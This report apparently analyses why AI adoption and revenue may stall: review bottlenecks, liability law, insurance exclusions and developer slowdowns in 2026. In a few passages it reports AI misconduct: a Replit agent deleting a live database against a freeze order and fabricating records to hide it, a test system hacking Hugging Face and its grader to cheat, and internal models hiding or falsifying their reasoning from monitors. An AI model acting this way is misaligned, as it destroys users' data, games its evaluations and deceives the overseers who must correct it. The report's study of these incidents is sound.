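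Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with an easily verified result and how well it does on open-ended ones. In one of their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers that AI agents had written. If the gap persists, AI sales will concentrate in fields like programming, where output is easy to check. A checking bottleneck would produce the same pattern. But the *Remote Labor Index* is some evidence against a growing chasm, because scores on it have risen very quickly even though people, rather than automated tests, judge its projects.

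The three explanations make different predictions about what would get a stalled company moving.

| | Checking bottleneck | J-curve | Institutions set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company adds qualified reviewers | Accepted work rises within weeks | Little changes until the company reorganises | Little changes where a rule or custom blocks the use |
| Two more years pass with the same reviewers | The queue grows or the company orders less | Returns improve as reorganisation pays off | Returns improve if the institutions change |
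| Companies with the best returns | Those whose AI output is cheap to check | Those that began reorganising early | Those in countries or industries with accommodating rules |

The explanations also overlap. Moving forty drafters into reviewing, as in the earlier example of a team of fifty, would both remove a checking bottleneck and be the kind of reorganisation that the J-curve describes. A clinical trial is a form of checking that takes several years to produce results. The differences matter to an investor mainly because the problems could take different amounts of time to resolve. A company could hire more reviewers within months if enough qualified people were looking for work, but it may need years to rebuild its processes, and it has little control over when a legislature changes the law.

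So far the J-curve and institutional explanations account for more of the evidence from outside software than limits on checking do. Webb's client never got far enough for drafts to pile up, and the delays that Slok expects in banking and health care come from processes and privacy rules. Software has the clearest queues, but the company that He and colleagues studied responded to its queue by reviewing less and spending more on AI. Evidence that checking stalls deployment would have to come from customers who moved past the trial, built up a backlog and then cut their orders because of it. Such customers are most likely to be heavy users in regulated professions, where sending out unread work is hardest to defend.

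## Liability and insurance costs

Laws, contracts and insurance policies determine what share of the damage from AI errors a company pays for, so changing any of them can affect how much AI the company buys.

### Checking, waiting or taking the risk

Suppose a company uses AI to handle customers' complaints. Each case brings in $20 after the AI fee. A human check costs $15 and catches 90% of errors. One case in a hundred contains an error, and each error that gets through costs the company L dollars. Its average profit per case is:

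- without a check: 20 − (0.01 × L)
- with a check: 20 − 15 − (0.001 × L)

| Cost to the company of each error | Profit per unchecked case | Profit per checked case | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $5.00 | $3.50 | Skip the check |
| $3,000 | −$10.00 | $2.00 | Check every case |
| $5,000 | −$30.00 | $0.00 | Wait, since AI earns nothing |

The company does best to skip the check if an error costs it less than about $1,667, and to check every case if an error costs it between $1,667 and $5,000. At $5,000, even checked cases make no profit, so deployment stalls.

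A shortage of reviewers limits AI use only when the cost of an error falls in a middle range. The team of ten from the earlier example can check 120 of the 600 cases that AI handles each day. If each error costs $1,500, the company sends out all 600 cases unread and earns $3,000 a day. If each error costs $3,000, every unchecked case loses money, so the company uses AI for only the 120 cases it can check and earns $240 a day. It buys 80% less AI, although the AI system and the number of reviewers are the same.

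Catalini and colleagues want to remedy the use of unchecked AI output with liability rules that make companies pay for more of the rare, severe damage their AI systems cause. In this example, the rules would work, but they would also create the checking bottleneck that loses the AI developer most of its sales.

More accurate AI has the opposite effect. If only one case in 500 contained an error and each error cost $5,000, the company would earn $10 on an unchecked case and $4 on a checked one. It would go from not using AI to using it unchecked, without ever needing more reviewers.

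### Rules on oversight and liability

Some laws require human oversight directly. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override their results and stop them. Companies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. For large companies, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

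Article 14 does not generally require a person to read every result. The main exception is identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In other cases, a bank could probably comply by having trained staff monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong. So the law wouldn't necessarily limit a company's AI output to what its staff can read.

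These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Some companies may be preparing early, but Article 14 is unlikely to explain weak AI revenue in 2026.

The revised EU Product Liability Directive takes effect sooner. Member states must apply it to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defect even if nobody was negligent. A court can presume a defect if the case is too technically complex for the injured person to prove one.

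Only individuals can claim under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, and only for harm such as injury, property damage or lost personal data. A company that loses money because of a faulty supply agreement can't claim under it. It therefore matters more to makers of medical software or household robots than to companies selling AI for office work. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, which leaves most disputes between businesses to contracts and national law.

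The value of a check to a company depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a check helps only by reducing the number of errors. Under a negligence rule, a company that took reasonable care may owe nothing for the errors its reviewers missed. In the example above, the company would then earn $5 on each checked case however much damage an error did. Companies would therefore keep using AI at damage levels where they would stop under strict liability, and injured customers would bear the losses.

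The United States has no general law on AI liability, so courts apply older rules. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a ChatGPT summary that falsely accused him of embezzlement. OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and the journalist who received the summary quickly found out that it was false. The decision leaves much of the checking to the user. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), by contrast, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for a refund rule its chatbot had made up, and did not expect the customer to check the chatbot's answer against the rest of the website.

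Two other American rulings made it easier to sue AI suppliers. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a rejected job applicant sue the maker of screening software on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI after her son died by suicide. Both rulings came early in their cases, and neither judge found the company liable.

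AI suppliers' contracts usually cap what they will pay, which leaves the remaining risk with the companies that use AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. An AI developer may therefore lose more money from customers becoming cautious than from being sued.

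### What errors have cost so far

The best-known penalties for unchecked AI text have been against lawyers, and they have mostly been small. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Federal court rules already required the lawyers to make reasonable inquiries before signing the brief, and a legal database search would have exposed the fake cases within minutes.

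Fines have not stopped lawyers from filing citations invented by AI. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations because she thought fines were not deterring others. Lawyers are trained to check citations and have a clear duty to do it, so most of these cases probably happened because the expected penalty was too low, not because the lawyers lacked the capacity to check.

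In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte had to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report it had written for the Australian government with the help of AI, after an academic found invented references in the report. A person checking the references before publication could have caught them.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite an instruction to freeze all changes, then made up about 4,000 records to hide the damage. To protect the customer, someone would have had to stop the agent before it acted, rather than check its work afterward. A technical lock on the database would have been safer than a request for permission, since most testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command.

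When an AI service answers the public directly, a person has no time to check each answer first. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that a solar company in Minnesota sued Google for $110 million because Google's AI search summaries had wrongly stated that a state attorney general was suing the company. Even without human review, Google could have used software to hold back claims that a named company was facing legal action.

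Character.AI, which let users talk with invented characters, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Futurism reported that the company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Investors had once valued it at over $1 billion. In early December, a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval, according to Character.AI.

The lawsuits may not have been the main cause of the collapse. Google had hired Character.AI's founders in 2024, and the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations in late 2025. Nobody could have read every conversation as it happened. Age checks, more testing before release and software that alerts staff to signs of distress need far fewer reviewers and might have prevented some of the harm, though no one can say whether they would have prevented any particular death.

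The largest known payment is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay to settle a lawsuit over its use of pirated copies of books. Reviewing the models' answers would have made no difference because the case did not concern their output, but lawyers could have checked where the books came from.

So far, human review of AI output would have prevented the cheap cases more reliably than the expensive ones. The types of lawsuits being filed also suggest this. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) said that most AI cases concern intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection or statements to investors. Human review might have prevented some of these, especially the discrimination cases, but many are about how a company built or described its AI system.

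Trout and colleagues report that American consumers filed some 800 AI lawsuits in 2025, 140% more than in 2024. But by one measure, AI use has grown faster than harm. An index of AI incidents doubled each year between 2023 and 2025, while an index of use grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by around 80% over the two years. The data are noisy, however, and the worst incidents have become more serious, from a false refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

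### How insurance turns a possible loss into a price

An insurer collects premiums from many companies and pays the few that suffer a loss. Suppose each of 1,000 companies has a one-in-1,000 chance every year of an AI error that costs it $50 million. Few could survive that loss, but an insurer that covers all 1,000 can expect about one a year. If it charges each company $75,000, it collects $75 million. With another $75 million of its own capital, it can pay for three losses. If the losses are unrelated, the chance of a fourth in the same year is about 2%.

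Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and a single fault would cause the loss at all of them at once. The insurer's average loss is still $50 million a year, but it now has a one-in-1,000 chance of owing $50 billion. If it had to hold that much capital, and its investors wanted an extra 10% a year for putting the money at risk, the premiums would have to bring in about $5 billion a year. Each company would pay roughly $5 million a year instead of $75,000.

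According to Tom's Hardware, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million caused by one company's AI agent, but not a thousand losses from one upstream failure. He called the latter a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

The market for AI models is concentrated enough to make this a serious concern. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of the models that businesses use, according to Trout and colleagues. Many software makers keep a second developer's model as a backup, and AI developers often fix faults quickly. A backup is most useful when a model stops working, but it does little against plausible errors that go unnoticed, because nobody knows to switch.

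One fault can cause a company many losses. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera that passes a whole run of defective products before anyone notices, which leads to thousands of identical claims. A person who inspected a few items from each run would probably have caught the fault, so in this case even limited human sampling could save the insurer a lot of money.

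Court rulings can also cause losses at many companies at once, without any technical fault. If an appeal court made every employer liable for biased screening software, claims would become more expensive at thousands of otherwise unrelated companies on the same day. Trout and colleagues list such rulings among the main sources of correlated loss.

Insurers also can't tell how carefully a customer checks its AI's output. Two companies may both run an AI agent that gives financial advice, but only one has trained staff review the risky answers. If the insurer charges both the same, the careful company overpays and may cancel, leaving the insurer with the careless one. CSIS compares AI with nine standard criteria for an insurable risk and finds that it clearly fails three: the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses, and how much the insurer knows about its customers.

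### Exclusions for AI

Many older policies cover AI errors because nobody thought to exclude them. Insurers call this "silent AI". The law firm Jones Day (2026) advised in April that traditional policies still covered many AI losses.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance. The office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for American insurers. Form CG 40 47 removes cover for injury, property damage and harm from advertising "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only the advertising cover, and CG 35 08 applies to harm from products and finished work.

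By April, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use ISO's generative AI exclusion forms or their own versions (Rosanes 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). The Information reported that month that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to CSIS.

*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 records of AI exclusions in state filings up to July, of which 2,369 were in force. A filing lets an insurer use the exclusion in a state, but it doesn't show how many customers have the exclusion in their policies, so the article's title goes further than the evidence. One of the people who wrote the exclusion forms told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know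 how many insurers were adopting them. AIG had told regulators that it had no immediate plans to use its own.

The CG 40 47 exclusion applies to claims connected with AI, whether or not anyone checked the work. A builder who used AI for one estimate and had an engineer review it could still lose cover if the estimate contributed to an accident. Berkley's separate "absolute" exclusion is broader and applies to professional liability insurance, which usually pays for losses from a faulty contract. It applies even when a policyholder fails to notice that material from someone else came from AI.

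Excluding AI errors from a company's insurance can make the company more careful, because it then has to pay for its own mistakes. Suppose each error costs $3,000 and the old policy paid half without raising the premium. The company paid $1,500 per error and didn't have people check the AI's output. After the exclusion, it pays the full $3,000, so it has every case checked, which limits its use of AI to 120 cases a day. The effect is weaker on a company with few assets. If its assets are worth $2 million, a $50 million judgment can cost its owners no more than a $2 million one, so it may still skip the checks.

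CSIS warns that insurance exclusions for AI will slow its adoption and could, at worst, stop it. It argues that for many businesses an activity they can't insure is "effectively prohibited", and compares AI with the Iranian oil tankers that sanctions cut off from insurance in 2012. But most major ports refuse uninsured tankers, whereas a company with an AI exclusion still has a general liability policy and can keep trading. Exclusions would come close to a ban only if customers or regulators started requiring AI cover.

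Some evidence suggests that fear of errors is holding companies back. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors. Over 90% wanted insurance designed for generative AI, though only about two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. These answers don't show that insurance would lead companies to adopt AI faster.

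### New policies and proposals

Some insurers see the gap as a business opportunity. Cowbell will start selling a separate AI liability policy to small and medium-sized American companies on 1 January 2027. The policy can pay when an AI agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or produces inaccurate output, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). It may also pay to correct or withdraw the output. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the policy will be sold on a "non-admitted" basis. This generally means that state regulators have not approved its wording and price, and that state guarantee funds won't pay claims if the insurer fails.

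In Britain, CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September, after Beazley made a similar move (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). American insurers, by contrast, remain focused on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

Some insurers want to check AI systems as well as cover them. Beazley asks applicants how they govern their AI systems, and Munich Re insures a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, according to CSIS. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that the start-up Harbor plans to monitor a company's AI agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. If this works, a company could replace some of its reviewers' work with software and an insurance premium. In the first example, a company that faced $3,000 per error could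 pay up to $20 a case for cover without losing money on unreviewed work. But unless the AI or the monitoring improved, an insurer would have to charge at least $30 a case to cover the expected damage.

The new AI coverage is still small. Policy limits reach about $50 million per customer, and CSIS reports that OpenAI could get only about $300 million in coverage. Insurers also exclude correlated risk from many policies. Chubb, for example, agreed to cover some AI incidents but not those that could hit many customers at once.

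*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, proposes ways to raise these limits into the billions by 2030. Insurers would share data on AI incidents, agree on definitions and require customers to meet technical standards. They would set premiums partly by testing each AI system, because records of past losses go out of date too quickly. They would also ask how much human oversight each system has and whether reviewers ever override the system. AI developers and cloud companies would supply data on how customers use their models, including whether the required human approvals happen.

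The paper proposes that AI developers insure one another against catastrophes through a jointly owned company. Investors could take on more of the risk by buying catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose some or all of their value if a disaster occurs. The government would cover the largest losses. The paper predicts that private insurers will offer almost no cover for disasters costing more than $50 billion.

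The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in a larger AI insurance market. Even so, the company estimates that an ordinary shortage of insurance would do only modest harm. It puts the difference between good and poor preparation at about $200 billion of American economic output in ten years' time, which is roughly 0.5% of the total and a tenth of the gain it expects from AI. The estimate is very rough because it adjusts just one number in an International Monetary Fund forecast, but a loss of that size spread over a decade would not look like a crash.

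### How large a loss would matter to investors

Known liability costs are tiny compared with AI revenue and investment. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement equals about eight days of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The four largest spenders invest more than $1.5 billion in data centres and other assets every day. A thousand fines the size of the one in *Mata v. Avianca* would total $5 million.

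Liability would have to become a regular and much larger expense to change investors' calculations directly. If 10% of AI revenue went to damages and premiums, the biggest hyperscalers would need $333 billion a year to break even, rather than the $300 billion that Goldman Sachs estimates. The extra $33 billion would pay for 22 settlements the size of Anthropic's every year.

A single loss of $50 billion would use up most of the four largest spenders' annual free cash flow of $62 billion. But they would be unlikely to pay all of it, because their contracts leave much of the risk with customers.

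A smaller loss could reduce AI revenue more if it hit many customers at once and led the rest to expect errors to cost more. Suppose a fault in a popular model costs 1,000 companies $20 million each, or $20 billion in total. Other companies then raise their estimate of the cost of an error from $1,500 to $3,000, start checking every case and cut their AI orders by 80%, as in the first example. If those other companies provided a fifth of $300 billion in annual AI revenue, the total would fall by 16%, or $48 billion a year, more than twice the original loss.

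Insurers could make the reaction worse by excluding AI from their policies after a major failure. Most business policies run for a year, so the exclusions would reach most customers within twelve months. Trout and colleagues compare this with insurers' exclusion of terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some building projects whose bank loans required terrorism cover stopped until the government stepped in. They warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years, although they base this partly on studies of cyberattacks.

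The comparison with 2001 is weaker for data centres. A bank lending to build one needs insurance against fire and other physical damage, and that cover stays in place even if insurers exclude errors in AI output. Such exclusions would therefore probably affect data-centre finance indirectly, by reducing AI sales, which would give lenders and hyperscalers some time to adjust.

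## Precautionary pullback by developers, customers and governments

If nobody can confirm that an AI system is safe, the people who would be held responsible for an accident may delay, restrict or withdraw it. This can cost the developer money even if no accident happens. Investors may then expect AI companies to need fewer chips and data centres, and sell shares in the suppliers long before anyone cancels an order.

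### When it pays to wait

Suppose a developer has finished a new model but isn't sure it is safe. On average, delaying it for more tests pays if:

p × q × L > D

Here p is the chance that the model has a serious fault, and q is the chance that the extra tests would lead the developer to find and fix it. L is the developer's loss if the fault isn't fixed, and D is the profit it gives up by waiting. If L is $50 billion, q is 0.5 and D is $1 billion, waiting is worth it on average when p is above 4%.

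A shortage of people who can test the model affects the decision to delay in two opposite ways. It leaves p uncertain, and a developer that can only place p somewhere between 0.1% and 10% may wait as a precaution. But the shortage also lowers q, because a delay achieves little if nobody is free to test the model during it.

The cost of delay, D, depends on whether rivals also wait. If they would take customers during the delay, D might be $3 billion, and waiting would be worthwhile only if p, the chance of a serious fault, were above 12%. If all the developers waited together, D might be $250 million, and a 1% chance of a serious fault would be enough to justify waiting. A developer that worries about safety therefore has good reason to ask its rivals to slow down too.

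### The call of 12 September

OpenAI had already become more cautious over the summer of 2026. In July it disclosed that an AI system it was testing had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for information that would let it cheat on the test. By August it also had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might meet the "critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's safety rules, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused efforts to train the most capable models and moved resources to safety.

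In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned about the race to build more powerful AI. Altman then told OpenAI's staff that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rival developers, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, and wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

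Altman agreed the same day and promised evaluators similar access to OpenAI. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

### How far the argument concerns checking

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

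Both reasons concern human oversight, but only a small part of either is about how much output people can check. Hiring more people to read AI output would not show a developer how to train agents that don't behave this way. Amodei mainly wanted time for research. He thought an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, whereas a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. In the formula above, he was arguing that q had risen.

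An earlier open letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported, had a similar emphasis. According to the blog Noahpinion, the letter makes three claims: developers are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and the ability to slow down would help. None of these claims depends on a shortage of reviewers.

Checking capacity matters more to Amodei's first step, because he wanted developers to give outside evaluators enough time to confirm that their safeguards work. Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him admitting that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

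The Hugging Face incident also weakens the case for machine checking, because the agents tried to hack the "grader" that was evaluating their work. A company that relies on software to check its AI agents has to prevent them from tampering with that software.

### Chip shares on 14 September

Markets reopened on Monday 14 September. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, gave prices from that morning in New York.

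| Share or index | Change by late morning |
|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | almost −6% |
| Intel, AMD and Marvell (chips) | −5% to −6% |
| Nvidia | over −3% |
| Amazon | −1.6% |
| Meta | +1.4% |
| Microsoft | +1.6% |
| Alphabet | almost +2% |

In Asia, where trading had already closed, the memory-chip maker SK Hynix lost 6.4% and the Japanese investment company SoftBank, a large backer of OpenAI, lost 10.7%, according to *发展AI，要有重大变化？* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. The report also shows Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta falling slightly before the New York market opened, so their gains came only after regular trading began.

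Oil also rose above $108 a barrel that day, the yield on ten-year American government bonds touched 5%, and markets increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. Such news usually hurts most shares, including hyperscalers', so the gap between chipmakers' and hyperscalers' returns is better evidence of a reaction to Amodei's essay than the fall in chip shares alone. But chip shares tend to swing more than the market, and nervous investors might have moved into Alphabet and Microsoft on any bad day.

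A 6% fall also doesn't mean investors expected the boom to end. If they saw a 20% chance of a slowdown that would cut chipmakers' future income by 30%, the shares would be worth 6% less.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) reported that analysts expected any weakness to be brief because demand for chips and computing power still exceeded supply. They were right at first about the wider market, as the Nasdaq Composite index set a record in October. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St., but by then investors had other worries, including how companies would pay for their data centres.

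### Who would lose from a slowdown

Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt the companies that sell chips and other infrastructure far more than the hyperscalers that buy it. As long as AI keeps improving exponentially, Microsoft, Amazon and Google will keep building to meet demand. If progress slows, they can stop adding data centres and earn money from those they have. Luria compared this with Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which increased its cash flow.

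If the four biggest spenders cut their planned 2026 capital spending by a quarter without losing any revenue, they would keep about $180 billion more a year, almost three times their recent free cash flow. Their suppliers would lose the same amount in sales. A precautionary pullback could therefore cause a correction in capital spending and chip shares while hyperscalers' shares rose.

Luria's argument assumes that existing data centres would stay busy. Hyperscalers rent some of their capacity to developers for training, and might lose part of that income if developers trained fewer models. For now, demand exceeds their capacity, so they could probably rent it to others.

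Dan Ives, another well-known technology analyst, doubted that spending was in danger. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, he argued, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up. Chinese developers were not slowing down, and one of them, Z.AI, had raised another $5 billion that weekend.

Ives and Luria disagree less than it seems, because they were describing different slowdowns. Ives described a pause by two companies, which would mostly move orders from one buyer to another. Luria's forecast requires the whole industry to slow. He called such a slowdown an all-or-nothing game and doubted that it had started, because no developer had announced a moratorium on training.

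### Commercial motives

Critics said the call served the interests of the people making it. Berkowitz reported that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for an end to open-source AI and for concentrating power in Anthropic. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that a small number of entities should not control AI. Common safety standards could cost a start-up proportionally more than a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

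Anthropic also had a financial reason to want a slower race. According to Huxiu, it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had signed computing deals worth about $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale and $1.25 billion a month with SpaceX. If every developer slowed down, Anthropic could spend less on training without losing customers. A newspaper column in August had already argued that slower growth could make the company more profitable before its share sale.

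Other facts fit this explanation less well. Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, partly for safety reasons. Musk's company rents computing power to Anthropic, so a slowdown could cost it sales. Opponents of a slowdown also had interests at stake. Abril (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO renews call for AI slowdown as Nvidia's urges acceleration* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called for faster development that same week. Nvidia would be among the biggest losers if orders fell.

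If developers acted on a warning, it would have the same effect on chip orders whether it was sincere or self-serving. Developers' actions after a warning are therefore more useful evidence for investors than their motives.

### What developers held back

| Announced in 2026 | Developer | What it held back | Later developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Frontier training efforts | GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 11 September |
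| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 was on sale by November |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Start moved from November to January at the earliest |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Pause continues until its misuse classifiers improve |

OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 because its researchers had raised security concerns, according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The company still released a newer model within about two months.

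Anthropic went further. It postponed pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve security and safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

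The pause on releases comes closest to the checking problem, although it depends on software rather than human reviewers. The software consists of misuse classifiers, which screen how people use a model, for example to block help with a cyberattack. Until these classifiers are good enough, Anthropic cannot sell new frontier models widely, however many lawyers or programmers its customers employ to check the output. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists the pause among steps that Amodei calls experiments rather than permanent commitments.

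Another of these steps should have little effect on sales. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research into more capable models. Amodei wants a law that sets this wait at 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that 14-day waits would add 84 days over six generations of models, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. The longer waits would add 360 to 540 days, closer to the year or two that Amodei asked for in September.

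The six-week delay doesn't seem to have alarmed Anthropic's investors. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November, to $98.85, after dipping below their initial price of $83 the week before, though one morning's trading is weak evidence that investors welcomed the caution. Anthropic was already short of computing power, and it could use chips it didn't need for training to serve paying customers.

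No hyperscaler is known to have cut its spending plan because of the September call. Microsoft cut its plan slightly in October because suppliers were late.

### Models that stay inside the company

A longer pause on releases may follow. On 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. It reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. The sources said the difficulty could significantly slow the AI boom.

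Oversight is difficult partly because checking is becoming less reliable. Researchers have monitored models by reading the reasoning that the models write before acting. The sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes omitted this reasoning or wrote a misleading version. Adding reviewers would not help much if the text they read misrepresented what the model was doing.

The sources were anonymous and many were probably already worried about safety, so their views may not be typical of staff. But the companies' replies were fairly candid. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly, and added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

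Some employees of AI companies favour keeping frontier models in-house and selling products built with them. A developer that used its best model only for its own research would still need chips, so Nvidia's sales might hold up for a while. But the model would bring in less revenue to pay for those chips, and the developer would have to borrow more, raise more from investors or cut spending.

### Too few evaluators

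Amodei's first step depends on a few people. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR therefore has to split its staff between the two companies.

Suppose six evaluators each spend 30 hours a week reading records of what an AI agent did, and each record takes two hours. Together they can read 90 records a week. The formula for checking a sample gives the rarest fault they could expect to catch.

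| Time available | Records read | Fault rate with a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 180 | 1 in 60 |
| Six weeks | 540 | 1 in 180 |
| 33 weeks | about 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A fault that could let agents take over other companies' computers would have to be much rarer than one in 1,000 before anyone called the system safe. In practice, evaluators use software to pick out suspicious records, and they examine a company's procedures as well as its models. But the calculation also assumes that an agent behaves the same way in tests as in normal use, which may no longer be true of the most advanced models.

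Anthropic could add reviewers quickly by using its own staff. At the same pace, the 100 or so employees now moving to safety work could read 3,000 records in two weeks. But they would lack the independence that outside reviewers were brought in to provide.

For now, the shortage of evaluators delays safety verification more than it delays sales. Evaluators verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess models, but Anthropic can release a model without their approval. That could change under the law that Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess the risks when they began training a frontier model, when they began using it internally and when they released it. Government or licensed testers could block both training and release. If each model had to pass three assessments instead of one, a shortage of testers would limit the whole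 industry.

### Governments

The American government has so far asked for checks rather than a slowdown. On 14 September, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Two weeks later, he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.

On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before those standards are set. All six companies will also be looking for qualified people in the same month. But because the commitments are voluntary, a missed deadline would not by itself keep a model off the market.

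The National Security Agency made a narrower request, asking OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, The New York Times reported in early December. Rumours that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption were already circulating when it announced its training delay, according to Nolan. In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to their findings. A government that fears one ability can ask developers to restrict that ability alone, which limits the effect on revenue.

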